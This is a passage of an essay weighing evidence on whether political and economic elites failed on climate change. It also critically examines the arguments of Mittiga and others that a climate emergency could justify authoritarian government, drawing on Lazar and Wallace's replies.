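The longer trends are more encouraging, and they show that some elites have done a good deal more than others. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly reducing their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the previous decade. These economies produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, and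 China accounts for half of the emissions avoided this way.

The fairest standard for judging whether all this is adequate is probably what governments themselves promised. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes before it reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years at the current rate. CSIRO gives 24 years for 2°C, but emissions would have to fall quickly to meet even that goal, and they have not clearly started to fall.

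Stoddard and colleagues note that countries complied fully with their specific targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for industrialised countries. The targets were far too small for the problem. So at the international level, governments failed more by making weak promises than by breaking them, although rich countries did repeatedly go back on promises of money for poorer ones. Elites have also sometimes listened to scientists, as when governments acted on warnings about the ozone layer in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

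### Who had the power to act

The claim that elites had the power to act is harder to test, because influencing policy is different from being able to carry it out. The best-known evidence on influence in the United States is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with average incomes and among those at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

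When Gilens and Page put all three groups into one statistical model, the affluent and interest groups had substantial influence on policy and average citizens had almost none. The estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.03 for average citizens. Newspapers reported the study as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

Other political scientists then reexamined the statistics. Affluent and average citizens usually want the same things (the correlation between their views was 0.78), which makes it hard to tell whose views affect policy. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) ran simulations and found that the model tends to understate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) looked at the only 185 cases in which most affluent people wanted one thing and most middle-income people wanted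 another. The affluent got their way in 53% of these cases and middle-income people in 47%.

Gilens and Page think that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too don't have much power. This seems right, because agreeing with a decision isn't the same as influencing it. But the replies show that the data can't support the claim that average citizens have no influence. The original model also explained only about 7% of the variation in what governments did.

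More importantly for climate change, the same study found that changes supported by four fifths of affluent Americans became policy only about 45% of the time, compared with about 18% for changes supported by only a fifth. So the affluent were fairly good at blocking changes but much less good at getting them adopted. "Affluent" here means people at the 90th income percentile, who are well-paid professionals, not the small group that makes policy in Washington.

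American climate policy shows the same difference between the power to block and the power to act. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never submitted it for ratification, because the Senate would have rejected it. Clinton could not bring the United States into the treaty without the senators, who had the power to keep it out.

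The premise is most convincing for things that an elite could do alone. ExxonMobil could have told the public what its scientists had found, and nobody would have stopped it. But it could not have ended the world's use of oil, because its competitors would have sold more.

### Whether interest explains the failure

Stoddard and colleagues offer the broadest case that interest and power explain the record. Isak Stoddard and Kevin Anderson chose nine subjects, including international climate governance, the fossil-fuel industry, economics, energy supply, inequality and lifestyles, and invited two other authors to review the research on each. They chose each pair partly because its members read the research differently, as an internal check, but they also gave priority to people who were good at criticising orthodox views.

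Power came up in all nine reviews, and the team made it the common thread of the paper, as one would expect from authors chosen this way. They also use the word so broadly that it covers oil lobbying, the dominance of mainstream economics and "narrow techno-economic mindsets". Almost any failure would seem to involve power in this sense. To their credit, they say any attempt to find a single clear narrative was misguided.

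Stoddard and colleagues' narrower findings are more useful. Fossil-fuel companies lobbied against climate policies around the world while claiming to support the Paris Agreement. Stoddard and colleagues also think this lobbying explains why the agreement never explicitly mentions reducing fossil fuel use. Oil-exporting states stalled the talks, so even banning oil companies from the negotiations would leave state-owned ones represented through their governments.

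Stoddard and colleagues also considered whether badly designed institutions explain the failure to act. Climate talks work by consensus, which critics say inflates the influence of small groups of countries and produces agreements weak enough for everyone to accept. Stoddard and colleagues accept that such flaws explain part of the failure, but they think deliberate political strategy, unequal power and a lack of leadership explain more. Their judgement comes from reading the literature, and another team might have weighed the causes differently.

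The two explanations, interest and incapacity, also overlap more than the argument implies. If Saudi Arabia blocks a sentence about oil, it acts out of interest, but it can do so only because the rules give it a veto. Countries that wanted the sentence are then unable to include it. Much of the evidence that some elites acted from interest is therefore also evidence that others could not act. The argument's conclusion is sound for the elites who blocked action, but it does not necessarily apply to those they blocked.

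### Kemp's "agents of doom"

In his chapter, Kemp extends the argument from climate change to nearly all man-made catastrophic risks. He argues that a few powerful producers, the "Agents of Doom", create these risks and have also played a leading part in obstructing society's response to them. He adds that the same groups tend to benefit when governments use emergency powers. This is a stronger version of the five-premise argument's conclusion, because it implies that a crisis would give power to the people who caused it.

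Kemp returned to the claim in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse. In *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (Carrington, 2025), a Guardian interview about the book, he said the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil-fuel industry compete for profit and power while covering up the risks. CSER, the Cambridge centre for research on existential risk where he has worked, quotes his summary of an earlier article, which blames "secretive, unchecked, power" for nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies. In the book, he traces the problem back thousands of years. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* reports his view that as wealth concentrates, it turns into political power and weakens societies from within. He proposes more democracy, including citizens' juries with a say over dangerous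 technologies.

The claim fits nuclear weapons very well, since nine states have them and a few officials control their use. It fits advanced AI fairly well, because only a few companies can build the most capable systems. However, several of those companies warn the public about their own products, which counts against a cover-up.

Climate change is the hardest case for this argument, because billions of people burn fossil fuels. Kemp argues that responsibility is still concentrated, since ten countries account for more than 75% of all historical emissions and the richest 10% of people produced 52% of emissions between 1990 and 2015. But ten countries can contain billions of people, most of whom have no say over energy policy. The richest 10% includes more than 600 million people, among them much of the middle class in Europe and North America. The richest 1% is closer to the small elite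 Kemp has in mind, but it produced only 15% of emissions. His evidence on organised denial and lobbying supports the argument better, because it concerns what a small number of firms and their allies deliberately did.

Kemp also argues that concentrated responsibility is good news, since it makes the culprits easier to target. That may be too optimistic, because opponents with a lot of money and allies in government can be hard to beat even when they are easy to identify.

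The Irish Times review of *Goliath's Curse* calls the book powerful and impressive but a little too sure of itself, and finds Kemp better at diagnosing problems than at solving them. Kemp urges voters to elect leaders who will scrap nuclear weapons, technology monopolies and fossil fuels, an appeal the review calls "far too vague". This is a fair criticism of his remedies, but his diagnosis could still be right. The more serious objection is that ordinary people also have a stake in the fossil-fuel economy.

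### Workers, homeowners and voters

The political scientists Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, call the story of elite capture "partly true". They have no doubt that carbon-heavy businesses use money to get their way, by funding friendly politicians, paying people who deny climate change and sometimes handing out bribes. But they don't think anyone can draw a neat line between a public that wants action and a few oil executives who prevent it. Most people own something whose value depends on cheap energy, such as a car, a house in the suburbs or a pension fund with shares in industry, and many of them understandably fear climate policy.

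They also worry that people who believe a greedy few have captured the state may decide they need a strong leader to crush those few. The complaint that elites failed can therefore end up supporting the concentration of power in a new leader, even though the people who make it usually want to prevent that.

Lazar and Wallace draw on Matto Mildenberger's idea that polluters enjoy "double representation". Mildenberger sets it out in *Carbon Captured* (2020), a study of climate politics in Norway, the United States and Australia. Polluting industries have allies on the right, through business groups, and on the left, through the unions whose members work in mines, refineries and steel plants. When a coal company loses access to ministers after an election, the miners' union may have access to the new ones. This helps explain why changes of government often do less for the climate than voters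 expect.

Double representation partly supports the elite argument, because it describes organised groups getting privileged access to policy. But the union leaders who use that access are often doing what their members want. A miner who expects to lose a good job and never find another is defending his own interest, and most people would hesitate to call him part of an elite.

Voters have also rejected climate policies directly. In 2016, Washington State voted on a carbon tax that would have started at $15 a tonne, with the revenue returned to the public mostly through cuts in other taxes. About 59% voted against it. Two years later, about 57% voted against a carbon fee that would have paid for clean energy and other environmental projects. Oil companies spent around $30 million to defeat the second measure, which suggests that money made a difference, although the 2016 tax lost by more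 when its opponents had spent very little. Some environmental groups had refused to support the 2016 tax because they wanted the revenue spent rather than returned.

In France, protests rather than a vote stopped an increase in the carbon tax. The government had planned to raise the tax from €44.60 a tonne to €55 in January 2019, but the "yellow vest" protests against higher fuel prices began in November 2018, and within weeks it cancelled the increase. A powerful president with a large majority in parliament had tried to act and the public stopped him, which weakens the claim that leaders are simply unwilling. But many protesters complained that the president, Emmanuel Macron, had just abolished most of France's wealth tax, so that drivers were paying more while the rich paid less. Some of the anger at the climate policy was therefore anger at elites.

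### What people say they would pay

*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of those interviewed, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 89% wanted their government to do more. On this evidence, leaders who blame the public for their own inaction have misjudged public opinion.

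Respondents who said yes did not have to pay anything, though, and the question did not say who would spend the money or on what. A real carbon tax has a set rate and start date, and its opponents run advertisements about petrol prices. Support was also lower in the richest fifth of countries (62%) than in the poorest fifth (78%), though people in rich countries emit far more. The survey shows that most people care about the problem and accept the idea of paying something, but not that they would accept any particular policy.

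On average, people guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens would give the 1%, but the true figure was 69%. People who were more optimistic about others were also more willing to give, which fits the results of the climate-fund games. If politicians underestimate the public in the same way, some may have held back from policies that voters would have accepted.

Washington State offers some support for this. After voters had twice refused a carbon price, the legislature passed a law in 2021 that caps emissions and makes large polluters buy permits. When opponents tried to repeal it by referendum in 2024, about 62% of voters chose to keep it. The permits work a lot like a tax, but by then the law was already paying for things such as free public transport for young people. A leader who treats a lost referendum as proof that nothing can be done may be giving up too early.

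### Could they not act, or would they not?

The dispute depends on whether elites were unable or unwilling to act, and the answer probably differs from one elite to another. The fossil-fuel companies that spread doubt about findings they knew to be sound are better described as unwilling, because they needed nobody else's consent to be honest. For governments the answer is much less clear. Some leaders may fall in between, able to act but afraid of losing the next election. Such a leader is unwilling in one sense, but might act differently if voters had less influence.

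Several kinds of evidence could help separate these explanations. The simplest is what leaders do when nobody can stop them. British governments froze the tax on petrol and diesel year after year from 2011, though they had the votes in parliament to let it rise with inflation. They may have been afraid of drivers, which is the middle possibility again, but more authority over parliament would not have changed that.

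Leaders' failed attempts can also show what they wanted. Barack Obama supported a bill to cap American emissions, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 by 219 votes to 212 but never came to a vote in the Senate. He later tried to limit power-plant emissions through the EPA. A leader who tries another route after the first is blocked probably does want to cut emissions. Announcing a target for 2050 without ever asking for the powers to meet it is much weaker evidence of that.

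Comparing governments with more and less power in the same country would be better still. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 under Julia Gillard, who had no majority and needed the votes of a Green and several independents. Tony Abbott won a large majority in the lower house the following year and abolished the carbon price in 2014. His government had more power but did less because it had different aims. One country's experience isn't conclusive, and Abbott had promised voters he would abolish the carbon price. But the case shows why leaders' aims matter as much as their ability to pass laws.

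If a company or government starts to act when its incentives change but its powers do not, it already had the power to act. Stoddard and colleagues observe that powerful fossil-fuel interests can shift their positions under enough pressure from investors, regulators and the public, though they are not convinced by the companies' new plans. The recent fall in emissions in 40 economies is harder to interpret, because cheap solar panels have made acting both easier and more attractive. Kemp argues that most emission cuts would pay for themselves once governments count the health benefits, so countries have no good reason to wait for each other. This is a strong argument against delay today, but a much weaker criticism of delay in 1990, when solar power cost many times what it does now.

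Leaders' failure to act is only weak evidence that they didn't want to if others could block them. Suppose there is an even chance that a country's leader wants to cut emissions. A leader who doesn't want to never will, and one who does will still fail 90% of the time because the legislature, the courts and the provinces can all block the cuts. If the leader fails, the chance that he wanted to succeed drops only from 50% to about 47%, because willing leaders usually fail too. In a country where a willing leader fails only 20% of the time, the same failure would reduce the chance to about 17%.

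These numbers are also invented, but they show why the same record can mean very different things in different countries. The more divided power is, the less a leader's failure reveals about what he would do with more of it. This weakens the argument against trusting elites, but it gives little support to the argument for trusting them. In the earlier example of a minister acting without parliament, discretion was worth giving only if there was more than an 80% chance that the minister's interests matched the public's. A leader with a 47% chance of wanting to cut emissions falls well below that threshold, so anyone who proposes giving him more power needs better evidence than the claim that others blocked him.

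## The argument that a climate emergency can justify authoritarian power

Some writers think the danger of climate change could justify authoritarian power. If ordinary politics is leading to catastrophe, they argue, a government may have to override elections or rights to prevent it. Lazar and Wallace wrote their essay mainly to oppose this idea. The political theorist Ross Mittiga has made the best-known recent case for it. The idea is older than public worry about the climate, and its supporters have disagreed about who should be in charge.

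### Who was supposed to hold the power

The modern version of this argument began with fears about population growth. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described herders who share a pasture. Each gains by adding another animal, but together they ruin the grass, which is a free-riding problem. (Russell Hardin, who wrote about trust, is a different person.) Garrett Hardin thought parents had a similar incentive to have too many children, and one of the essay's headings was "Freedom To Breed Is Intolerable". His remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", like the laws against bank robbery. He meant coercion that most of the people affected had accepted, so he was asking for laws, not a dictator. He also warned that officials with wide discretion are especially liable to corruption, and asked who would watch them.

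The economist Robert Heilbroner thought humanity might survive only under governments that could command much more obedience than democracies can. He made this argument in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect*, which began as an essay in The New York Review of Books in January 1974. Kirkus Reviews quoted his call for a "tradition-oriented, static society" and noted that his own conclusions pained him. Heilbroner was vague about who should rule. The political scientist William Ophuls, in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977), expected people with ecological expertise to make the main decisions and everyone else to have a smaller say.

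Several emergencies that these writers and their contemporaries feared turned out differently than they expected. Heilbroner worried more about waste heat from industry than about carbon dioxide, and the worldwide famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s never came. But some governments acted on the fear of overpopulation. According to Lazar and Wallace, the rocket scientist Song Jian came across these arguments and pushed for China's one-child policy, which led to forced abortions and sterilisations. The policy lasted until the end of 2015, but Lazar and Wallace think economic growth better explains the fall in Chinese births. In India, Indira Gandhi's government sterilised millions of people while it ruled under emergency powers, and voters removed it at the next election, in 1977.

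By the 2000s the main worry was the climate. In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith called for government by trained experts and expressed admiration for Singapore. Some prominent scientists were also losing patience with democracy. *Exceptional Circumstances*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quotes the climate scientist James Hansen as saying in 2007 that "the democratic process does not work". It also reports that James Lovelock compared climate change to war in 2009 and thought that dealing with it would mean abandoning democracy.

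In *The Coming of Environmental Authoritarianism* (2010), Mark Beeson, a scholar of Asian politics, suggested that authoritarian regimes in East and South-East Asia, though unattractive, might deal with environmental pressures better than some of the region's democracies. This was more a prediction than a recommendation. He also warned that states with little capacity would struggle, which matters because an authoritarian regime can still be unable to manage its forests.

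The Swedish writer Andreas Malm took Lenin as his model in *Corona, Climate, Chronic Emergency* (2020). He argues that social democrats assume they have plenty of time, but that if catastrophe strikes, "the reformist calendar is shredded" (quoted in Lazar and Wallace). Malm wants a mass movement to force existing states to take over the fossil-fuel companies and wind down their business, so the movement would decide how the state used its power.

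### Mittiga's argument

Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, doesn't propose a ruler. He asks when a government that limits rights, bypasses democracy and concentrates executive power could have a right to rule. His argument has five premises:

1. A government has a right to rule only if it keeps its people safe, now and in the future.
2. Normally it must also use its power in ways that the people under it can accept.
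3. When these two demands conflict, safety comes first.
4. Climate change is a grave threat to safety.
5. Democratic procedures and individual rights may prevent an adequate response.

If all five are true, a legitimate government may be permitted, or even required, to take authoritarian measures.

The first premise requires what Mittiga calls foundational legitimacy. The idea comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought people should accept almost any power that could end a war of all against all. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Mittiga thinks safety is necessary for legitimacy but usually not enough. He adds that safety has to last, so a peaceful and prosperous state may already lack foundational legitimacy if it couldn't cope with a plausible future threat.

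Mittiga's second premise is that the standards for contingent legitimacy change over time and loosen in emergencies. Today most people think that acceptable government requires democracy and rights, but in the seventeenth century Robert Filmer argued that kings were legitimate if they could trace their descent from Adam. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge one's detention in court during the American Civil War, and democracies delayed elections and restricted movement during the Covid-19 pandemic, often without losing their basic legitimacy.

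Mittiga puts safety first because people have to be alive to live well. Patrick Henry told a Virginia convention in 1775, "give me liberty or give me death!" Mittiga answers that Henry was objecting to authoritarian rule in normal conditions, when it wasn't needed to keep anyone alive. He also says a government can't use safety to justify authoritarian power if it is the source of the danger. In 2019 the Chilean government responded to protests over a metro fare increase with soldiers and curfews in the name of security. Mittiga thinks these measures were illegitimate because the government was the real threat to people's safety and had peaceful ways to restore calm.

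The third premise seems right when the choice is between postponing an election and letting the state collapse. It is much less obvious for smaller differences in risk. A government could save lives by tracking every car and fining every driver who speeds, but few people think that saving lives is enough to justify the policy. Climate change involves both kinds of danger. Each extra tenth of a degree will kill some people, and enough warming could threaten whole societies. Mittiga's argument depends on the threat being to whole societies, or at least close to that.

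Treating safety and democracy as rivals is also a problem. Lazar and Wallace argue that constitutional democracy keeps people safe by letting them compete for power without killing each other. The loser of an election can wait for the next one, while the loser of a struggle over a dictatorship may be imprisoned or killed. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in an online essay for the Journal of Democracy, likewise warns that solutions based on unchecked power would bring their own risks of catastrophe. These are response risks, meaning dangers created by trying to prevent or reduce another danger. Mittiga could accept all of this and count response risks as part of safety, but then safety would no longer clearly favour the authoritarian measure, and someone would have to estimate which danger is greater.

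To support the fourth premise, Mittiga distinguishes two emergencies. The emergency of effects is the harm climate change does, such as drought, famine and extreme heat. The emergency of action is the shortage of time to prevent worse harm. Some of his figures are too pessimistic. He cites a 2014 World Bank report that put the world on track for 4°C of warming by 2100, but recent UN estimates for current policies are closer to 3°C. He also writes that an even chance of staying below 1.5°C would take an 80% cut in emissions by 2030. The IPCC's 2018 report put the necessary cut in carbon dioxide emissions at about 45% from the 2010 level. These corrections don't make the 1.5°C goal achievable, and 3°C would still be very dangerous.

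His evidence for the fifth premise includes the defeated carbon taxes in Washington State and France, and a modest American light bulb standard from 2007, which set off a 12-year campaign that ended in its repeal. These cases show that voters and interest groups can stop climate policies, but they don't rule out a country adopting such policies democratically, and Washington State later did so.

### The measures Mittiga discusses

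Mittiga lists several things an authoritarian climate government might do. It might make people eat less meat, censor climate denial in the media, and nationalise, close or repurpose energy and farming companies. It might also bar people from public office if they had close ties to polluting industries or a history of climate denial, and set up institutions that could overturn referendums against carbon taxes.

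He calls the argument a warning, not an endorsement. He says governments should keep authoritarian politics from becoming legitimate by preventing the emergencies that only such politics could solve, and should stay within democratic limits whenever they can do enough that way. He also says that cutting emissions doesn't make a fully authoritarian regime like China's legitimate, though he allows that this might change decades from now if only abandoning liberal democracy could prevent collapse.

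But if a government that doesn't act adequately on climate change is illegitimate, as the warning implies, whatever its other virtues, then nearly every government today is illegitimate. Those same governments would use the emergency powers. A government might recover its legitimacy by acting, but after thirty years of inaction, there is little reason to expect that it will.

Some of the measures on the list are not especially authoritarian. Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947 through an ordinary act of parliament. Washington State remained a democracy when its legislature capped emissions after the lost referendums. Mittiga cites a Dutch court's 2021 order that Shell cut its emissions by 45% by 2030 as an example of limits on companies' property rights. But the court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, so in this case rights were a reason for climate action. An appeal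 court overturned the order in 2024.

Censorship and bans on candidates are more dangerous than nationalising power stations, because they make it harder for people to find out that a government is wrong and to replace it. A country that nationalises its power stations by mistake can sell them after the next election, but it may not get the chance if it has banned the critics who noticed the mistake.

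### Whether a crisis is an emergency

Lazar and Wallace accept that the climate situation is urgent and dangerous, but deny that it is an emergency in the legal sense. Anyone can call something a crisis, but an emergency exists only when the proper authority declares one under the law, which changes what the government is allowed to do. They compare a crisis to a declaration of love and an emergency to a marriage contract.

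A total of 2,364 governments at various levels had declared climate emergencies by late 2024, mostly without legal effect. Lazar and Wallace think this is confusing and possibly deadly, because people who get used to the word "emergency" may ignore a wildfire evacuation order.

In Lazar and Wallace's account, a government may use emergency powers against a danger that is urgent, sudden and temporary, when it can't wait for an ordinary law. Even then, legislatures normally have to consent and courts can review what the government does. The main difference is that the government acts first and deliberation comes afterwards. Lazar and Wallace say that climate change doesn't fit this pattern, because "there is time to make laws".

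The *Journal of Democracy* printed their essay in January 2025 with several replies. In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) says he knows of no credible scholar who thinks governments should use emergency powers without need. He repeats three tests from his earlier article. A measure must be necessary, meaning that no other viable option would work at the speed or scale required. It must also have a reasonable chance of ending the emergency, and it must be proportional, going no further than the danger requires. He adds that he drew on Lazar's own earlier work in setting these limits.

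Mittiga objects to the requirement that an emergency be sudden and temporary. He thinks Lazar and Wallace barely defend it and need it mainly to rule out climate change. They also define an emergency as whatever the proper authorities declare to be one. Mittiga replies that climate change seems to qualify under that definition, because 18 national governments and the European Union have declared a climate emergency.

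Lazar and Wallace make the stronger legal argument. A parliament that declares a climate emergency without granting new powers hasn't found that such powers are necessary. But a legal definition can't settle the moral question, since a country could rewrite its emergency laws to cover slow dangers. It matters more whether something urgent needs to be done that ordinary lawmaking can't do.

### The asteroid

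Mittiga imagines that scientists discover an asteroid that will probably hit Earth by the end of the century, with a good chance of ending civilisation and killing most life on the planet. Countries could prevent or greatly reduce the harm, but only by taking sweeping action together, starting immediately and continuing for decades. Mittiga thinks this would be an emergency that could justify special powers, even though the danger isn't sudden and the measures wouldn't be brief, and that climate change closely resembles it.

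Most people would probably call this an emergency in the everyday sense. Whether it calls for special powers depends on details he leaves open. Suppose the asteroid will arrive in 70 years and a mission to deflect it takes 40 years to prepare. Countries then have 30 years to spare, enough for even a slow parliament to pass the necessary laws. If the mission takes 69 years, they have one year to spare, and a two-year argument about the budget could make the mission too late. The date of the impact alone doesn't show whether ordinary law is too slow.

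Even with only one year to spare, special powers would be needed only to start the mission. Parliaments would then have 69 years to debate, fund and change it. So Mittiga seems right that an emergency doesn't have to be sudden. But a good reason to keep emergency powers temporary is that a government could otherwise rule by decree for a lifetime. Democracy Without Borders raises the same problem for climate change, which nobody ever finishes solving. A country that suspended democracy until the climate was safe might never restore it.

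Democracies have dealt with asteroids under ordinary law. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin, but it isn't obvious that emergency powers would have sped up the search more than a larger budget would have.

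Forecasts of danger can also change quickly. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3%. Within days, further observations reduced it to almost zero. A government that had taken special powers to deal with the asteroid would then have had to give them up, and many governments would have found a reason to keep them. Climate science is very unlikely to be overturned like that, but estimates of what a particular policy will achieve change often.

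Climate change also differs from the asteroid in ways that weaken the case for authoritarian power. Unlike an asteroid, fossil fuels provide millions of people with a living, so a government that cuts emissions has to decide who loses. One or two countries might also deflect an asteroid alone. Lazar and Wallace point out that no single country can stop climate change, so none could claim that authoritarian rule at home was necessary unless the other large emitters did the same. If a country with 1% of the world's emissions abolished its parliament and cut its emissions to zero, its people would still face nearly all of the warming. Authoritarian rule there would fail Mittiga's second test, a reasonable chance of success.

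The time available depends on the goal. For 1.5°C, too little time is left for any government, however powerful, to replace the world's cars, power stations and steelworks. For 2°C, there is still time to pass laws, but not for another three decades of delay.

Emergency powers are better suited to the effects of climate change. When a flood is coming, a mayor may need to order an immediate evacuation. Lazar and Wallace don't object to this. The Review of Democracy's *Why Eco-authoritarianism Is Not the Solution* introduces an interview in which they also discussed how well-designed emergency laws could be useful. Their essay describes how British Columbia mishandled wildfires by ignoring local expertise, and now agrees on plans in advance with First Nations and municipalities. If people have already deliberated about an evacuation, officials can order it quickly without excluding them from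 the decision.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

Lazar and Wallace's most important objection is that people who want emergency powers for the climate really believe that democracies *will not* act, rather than that they *cannot*. If so, the emergency powers would serve to reverse a decision rather than to save time.

Acting before parliament can meet is different from overruling it. If a dam bursts at three in the morning and a minister requisitions buses immediately, the minister is doing what parliament would almost certainly have agreed to, only sooner. But if parliament has all the time it needs to debate a carbon tax and rejects it by 60 votes to 40, a minister who then imposes the tax by decree is overruling parliament.

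Mittiga's necessity test doesn't settle which kind of case climate change is, because he doesn't say whether a law that parliament could pass but refuses to is still a "viable option". If such a law counts as viable, emergency powers are never necessary when parliament simply disagrees, and his argument supports very little that Lazar and Wallace would oppose. If it doesn't, a government may override any refusal it considers dangerous enough, and the test restrains governments much less than it first appears to.

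Some of his examples look weaker where governments have tried ordinary legislation. He thought restricting meat would normally count as an unacceptable intrusion, but in 2024 Denmark's parliament approved a tax on livestock emissions, to start in 2030, after negotiations that included the main farmers' association. The tax is modest and slow to arrive, but it is hard to call coercive limits on meat necessary while most countries haven't tried taxing it.

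However, "will not" can obscure who is refusing to act. Sometimes a majority wants to act and a minority with a veto prevents it, in which case removing the veto would be enough. Sometimes the people who refuse aren't the ones who will suffer. Elisabeth Ellis (2025) illustrates this with international flights in *Uma estranha defesa da governança democrática*, a Portuguese translation of another reply in the same issue. In the example, a hundred people represent everyone alive. In the past year, 89 of them have not flown at all and 96 have not flown abroad, while one frequent flyer causes more than half of the group's passenger emissions. Ellis asks how that person would justify the current rules to the other 99.

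This is a good reply to the idea that today's policies express the will of the people. But a national government with emergency powers would still depend on its own citizens, including the frequent flyers, and would have no more reason than before to care about a family on a small Pacific island. Ellis doesn't want such a government either, and argues that democracies have failed on climate because they have not been democratic enough. Writers at ZNetwork make much the same argument against Mittiga, who has since moved in a similar direction. In his 2025 reply, he puts his hopes in disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies with legal authority, and says the best politics for the climate may be both "more democratic and more authoritarian".

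### Whether anyone holds the view

Ellis says that nobody Lazar and Wallace discuss supports climate authoritarianism. Mittiga says much the same, and adds that they misread him. They quoted a line about "limiting reproduction" from his 2024 book and linked it to China's population policy. He replies that he meant contraception, tax incentives, and better education and jobs for women, and that he has never supported coercion like China's. He also denies wanting rule by experts or wanting to bar people with unorthodox climate views from office.

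The complaint is largely fair, because Lazar and Wallace present Mittiga as wanting measures that he only thinks might be justified in the worst case. But he did mention the measures himself. The ban on office-holding is on his list, and the same article includes population control among the ambitious policies that respect for individual autonomy has made unthinkable. Mittiga also says he doesn't claim that authoritarian regimes have succeeded on climate, but his 2021 article credits several of them with "implementing stringent climate policies". Readers could easily have misunderstood him, and many seem to have. Wallace (2025) recalls in *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?* that the article set off a viral backlash on Twitter.

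In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace reject the charge that they are attacking a straw man. Shearman and Smith wrote a book arguing for the view that Lazar and Wallace criticize, but more recent writers who want permanent authoritarian rule are much harder to find. Beeson predicts it, Malm wants a revolutionary movement, and Mittiga discusses what might be justified if everything else fails.

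The last kind of argument can still do some harm. The political scientist Macartan Humphreys notes that an earlier public exchange over the article in *Democracy and Climate Action* raises questions about work that depends on both moral and factual claims. Mittiga defends the moral claim that *if* only authoritarian measures could keep people safe, they could be legitimate. He leaves others to find out whether such measures would work. A politician who wants more power could quote the moral claim without mentioning that this factual question is still open.

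### How power would reach the right hands

Even if Mittiga's premises are all true and a country needs a government with authoritarian powers over energy and industry, somebody has to choose that government. The choice takes place in the same country and among the same interest groups that failed to pass a carbon tax.

Lazar and Wallace ask how the right people would come to hold power. Climate activists disagree about what should be done, and a few extremists would welcome mass death. Even if the right person took over, rivals would immediately try to seize that power, which would have just become more valuable.

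The political theorist Jan-Werner Mueller (2023) asks why an unaccountable government would tackle climate change at all. He argues that the interests now blocking climate action would be at least as powerful under a "climate-autocracy". Because authoritarian regimes are notoriously corrupt, he sees little reason to imagine neutral experts running one. He also imagines some climate scientists saying that the dictator's policies are too weak and trying to rally support for stronger ones. The dictator might then restrict academic freedom to restore order, and the country would lose both the criticism and any ideas that might have come with it.

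Another reason to expect capture is that someone who wants to rule without elections still needs the support of soldiers, officials and people with money. In a country whose economy relies on oil, much of that money comes from oil, so the new ruler would depend on the companies he was supposed to close. In *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, Emilie Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025) agree that interests that profit from carbon can capture policy in both democracies and autocracies.

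This argument doesn't apply equally everywhere. China imports most of its oil, and its leaders have strategic reasons to favor electric cars. A ruler who needs no campaign donations may also find it easier to ignore a coal company. But in such cases the country's economic interests explain much of the government's willingness to act, and authoritarian rule does not give Saudi Arabia or Russia the same interests.

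Choosing the right ruler once isn't enough either, because cutting emissions takes decades. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's new ruler has an even chance of being committed to the task, and that each year there is a 3% chance that a committed ruler dies, loses interest or gives way to someone with other priorities. A committed ruler would have about a 40% chance of still being in power and committed after 30 years, so the country would have about a 20% chance of both getting such a ruler and keeping him. A successor might share his aims, and elected governments also change course, usually far more often than this. But voters who regret a change can reverse it at the next election, while people ruled by a dictator who has lost interest in the climate may be unable to replace him during his lifetime.

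None of the earlier eco-authoritarians' answers to the selection problem is very convincing. Shearman and Smith would train the right people, which leaves open who runs the training and why the army would obey its graduates. Malm relies on a mass movement to keep the state on course. A movement strong enough to do that could probably win elections, and if it later fell apart, the state would keep the powers it had gained.

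### Pessimism about democracy

In *Rejecting Eco-Authoritarianism, Again* (2015), the philosopher Dan Coby Shahar argues that eco-authoritarianism is unattractive even to people who are very pessimistic about democracy. This answers anyone who accepts all the objections above but still feels that democracy is failing so badly that almost anything else is worth trying. Shahar doesn't defend the environmental record of market democracies.

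Shahar observes that the newer eco-authoritarians have given up on Soviet-style central planning and look to modern China instead. They still want a government that doesn't have to give way to citizens' rights or votes. He assumes for the sake of argument that the people in charge would be capable and well-meaning, setting aside the problem of how to select them. Even then, he argues, they would find it hard to govern effectively while staying independent of what citizens want, because good administration depends on citizens' knowledge and cooperation. Authoritarian regimes have responded to this difficulty by increasingly bringing citizens into the political process, giving up some of the independence that made them attractive to eco-authoritarians.

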